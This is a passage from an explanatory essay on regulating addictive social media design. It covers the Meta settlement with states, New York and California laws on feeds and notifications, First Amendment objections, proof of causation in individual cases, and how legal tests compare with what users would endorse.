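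*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cites court records for a sum of up to $16.8 billion. Either figure is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, more than the largest fine the DSA allows for a breach.

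The proposed terms would also change how the apps work for children. Meta would put a "hard cap" on daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays, check ages more robustly and limit features such as like counts. The evidence for these changes is uneven. Hiding like counts did not measurably improve wellbeing in Instagram's own test, and the time limits that worked in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were ones adults had chosen for themselves.

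The case settled, so neither the judge nor the jury decided whether the features were unlawful. Zuckerberg was due to testify but didn't.

### Laws on feeds and night-time alerts

Some states have regulated feeds and notifications directly, so that nobody has to prove harm in each case. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s a feed ranked on their personal data unless a parent agrees. It also requires a parent's consent for notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general adopts final rules. Her office published a draft in September 2025.

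California's SB 976, also from 2024, has similar rules on feeds. It extends the ban on alerts to school hours and requires certain default settings for minors, including a one-hour daily limit and hidden like counts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it as a restriction on speech. A federal judge blocked the rules on notifications at the end of 2024 but let the rules on feeds stand. In September 2025, an appeals court largely upheld that decision but also blocked the rule on like counts. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own challenges to the rules on feeds.

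### Is a feed protected speech?

People stay up scrolling to watch the videos and wouldn't do so for an endless feed of blank posts, so any harm from infinite scroll comes through what they watch. Ranking a feed also involves choosing what to put first, as a newspaper editor does. If a state can forbid a company to recommend posts because people find them too absorbing, it could presumably forbid a publisher to end chapters on cliffhangers.

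This objection has considerable force in American law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling and ordering other people's posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Before the states' trial, the same federal judge had ruled in related cases that Section 230 barred design claims based on the endless feed, and that the First Amendment barred claims about how often a platform sends its own alerts. She let other claims continue, including those over weak parental controls and the difficulty of deleting an account.

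One reply is that many features work the same way whatever content they deliver. An autoplay timer starts a chess lesson and a celebrity interview after the same five seconds, and a ban on alerts at 3 a.m. applies regardless of their content. The Supreme Court also left open whether its reasoning covers feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. A formula that maximises predicted clicks may not express any view about what readers should see, unlike an editor's choices. The appeals court in the California case thought the answer could differ between platforms.

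This reply works better for timers and night-time alerts than for ranking. A court can order a company to switch off autoplay without reviewing any videos. An order to make a recommender less focused on engagement changes which posts people see, and many rules in X's feed reflect somebody's judgement about quality. Companies could also describe any ranking weight as an editorial opinion. A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of this difficulty because the company can keep its feed if it warns people about the danger, though it may object to being made to speak.

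### One person's illness

A jury in a civil case has to find that the platform more likely than not contributed to this plaintiff's harm. Statistics rarely settle that. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers would become depressed anyway, and heavy use of an app raises the number to 15. The app made the difference for five of those 15, or one in three, and nobody can tell which five. If R is the risk with the app divided by the risk without it, the share is:

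share of cases due to the app = (R − 1) / R

The share exceeds 50 percent only when R is above 2. For a teenager who spends five hours a day on social media, the risk is 84 percent higher (R = 1.84), so the share would be 46 percent. That figure assumes the whole correlation is causal, which researchers dispute.

Besides averages, juries can consider when a plaintiff's symptoms began, whether they eased when the phone was away, and what a therapist wrote at the time. A platform can also worsen an illness that would have occurred anyway, and the "substantial factor" test doesn't require the platform to be the only cause. But people who suffered for other reasons may sincerely blame an app, and a sympathetic jury may agree.

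Regulators avoid this problem because they enforce duties owed to everyone. They still need evidence that a feature creates a risk and that removing it would help.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, argues that European regulators treat users as if they simply react to what is on the screen. In Mbioh's view, regulators blame autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications for compulsive use that also has personal and social causes. A lonely teenager whose app removes infinite scroll is still lonely and may switch to another app. The word "addiction" can also make ordinary enjoyment sound like an illness.

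The objection is partly about vocabulary. A law can cover people who use an app for longer than they intend without calling them addicts. Allcott and colleagues measured this kind of overuse, and Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act refers to excessive or compulsive use. Overuse can also have several causes at once. Loneliness may bring the teenager to the app and autoplay may keep them there until two in the morning, and a regulator can act on autoplay. Mbioh doesn't reject rules on design, but wants them combined with measures that address the other causes.

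### Legal tests and users' approval

The law and users' reflective judgement agree most closely on deception. Hardly anyone who understood a false countdown would approve of it, and European and American law both prohibit misleading shoppers. The match is much looser elsewhere:

| Design | What the law looks at | Would the user endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay for adults on a very large platform | Whether the company assessed and reduced the risk | Some would |
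| A ranked feed for a 17-year-old in New York | Age and a parent's consent | Some would |
| An accurate alert to a tired adult at 1 a.m. | Usually nothing specific | Many would not |
| A feed that the platform secretly makes duller after two hours | Possibly manipulation, though it reduces a risk | Some would, but might resent the secrecy |

Age is easy to write into a rule, but it is a rough measure of vulnerability. Age-based rules protect a 17-year-old who manages their time well but not an exhausted 40-year-old parent. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would recognise that circumstances can make adults vulnerable too, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the person's judgement, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports, and ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't qualify.

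Some scholars want the law to test autonomy more directly. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes a ban on design that subjects users to a company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. This comes closer to reflective endorsement, but a court would need a way to tell when a design undermines autonomy like this, and philosophers don't agree on one. A regulator could use experiments that ask people, before they open the app, whether they want autoplay that evening. If most declined and the company still turned it on for everyone, it would have trouble arguing that it gave users what they wanted.
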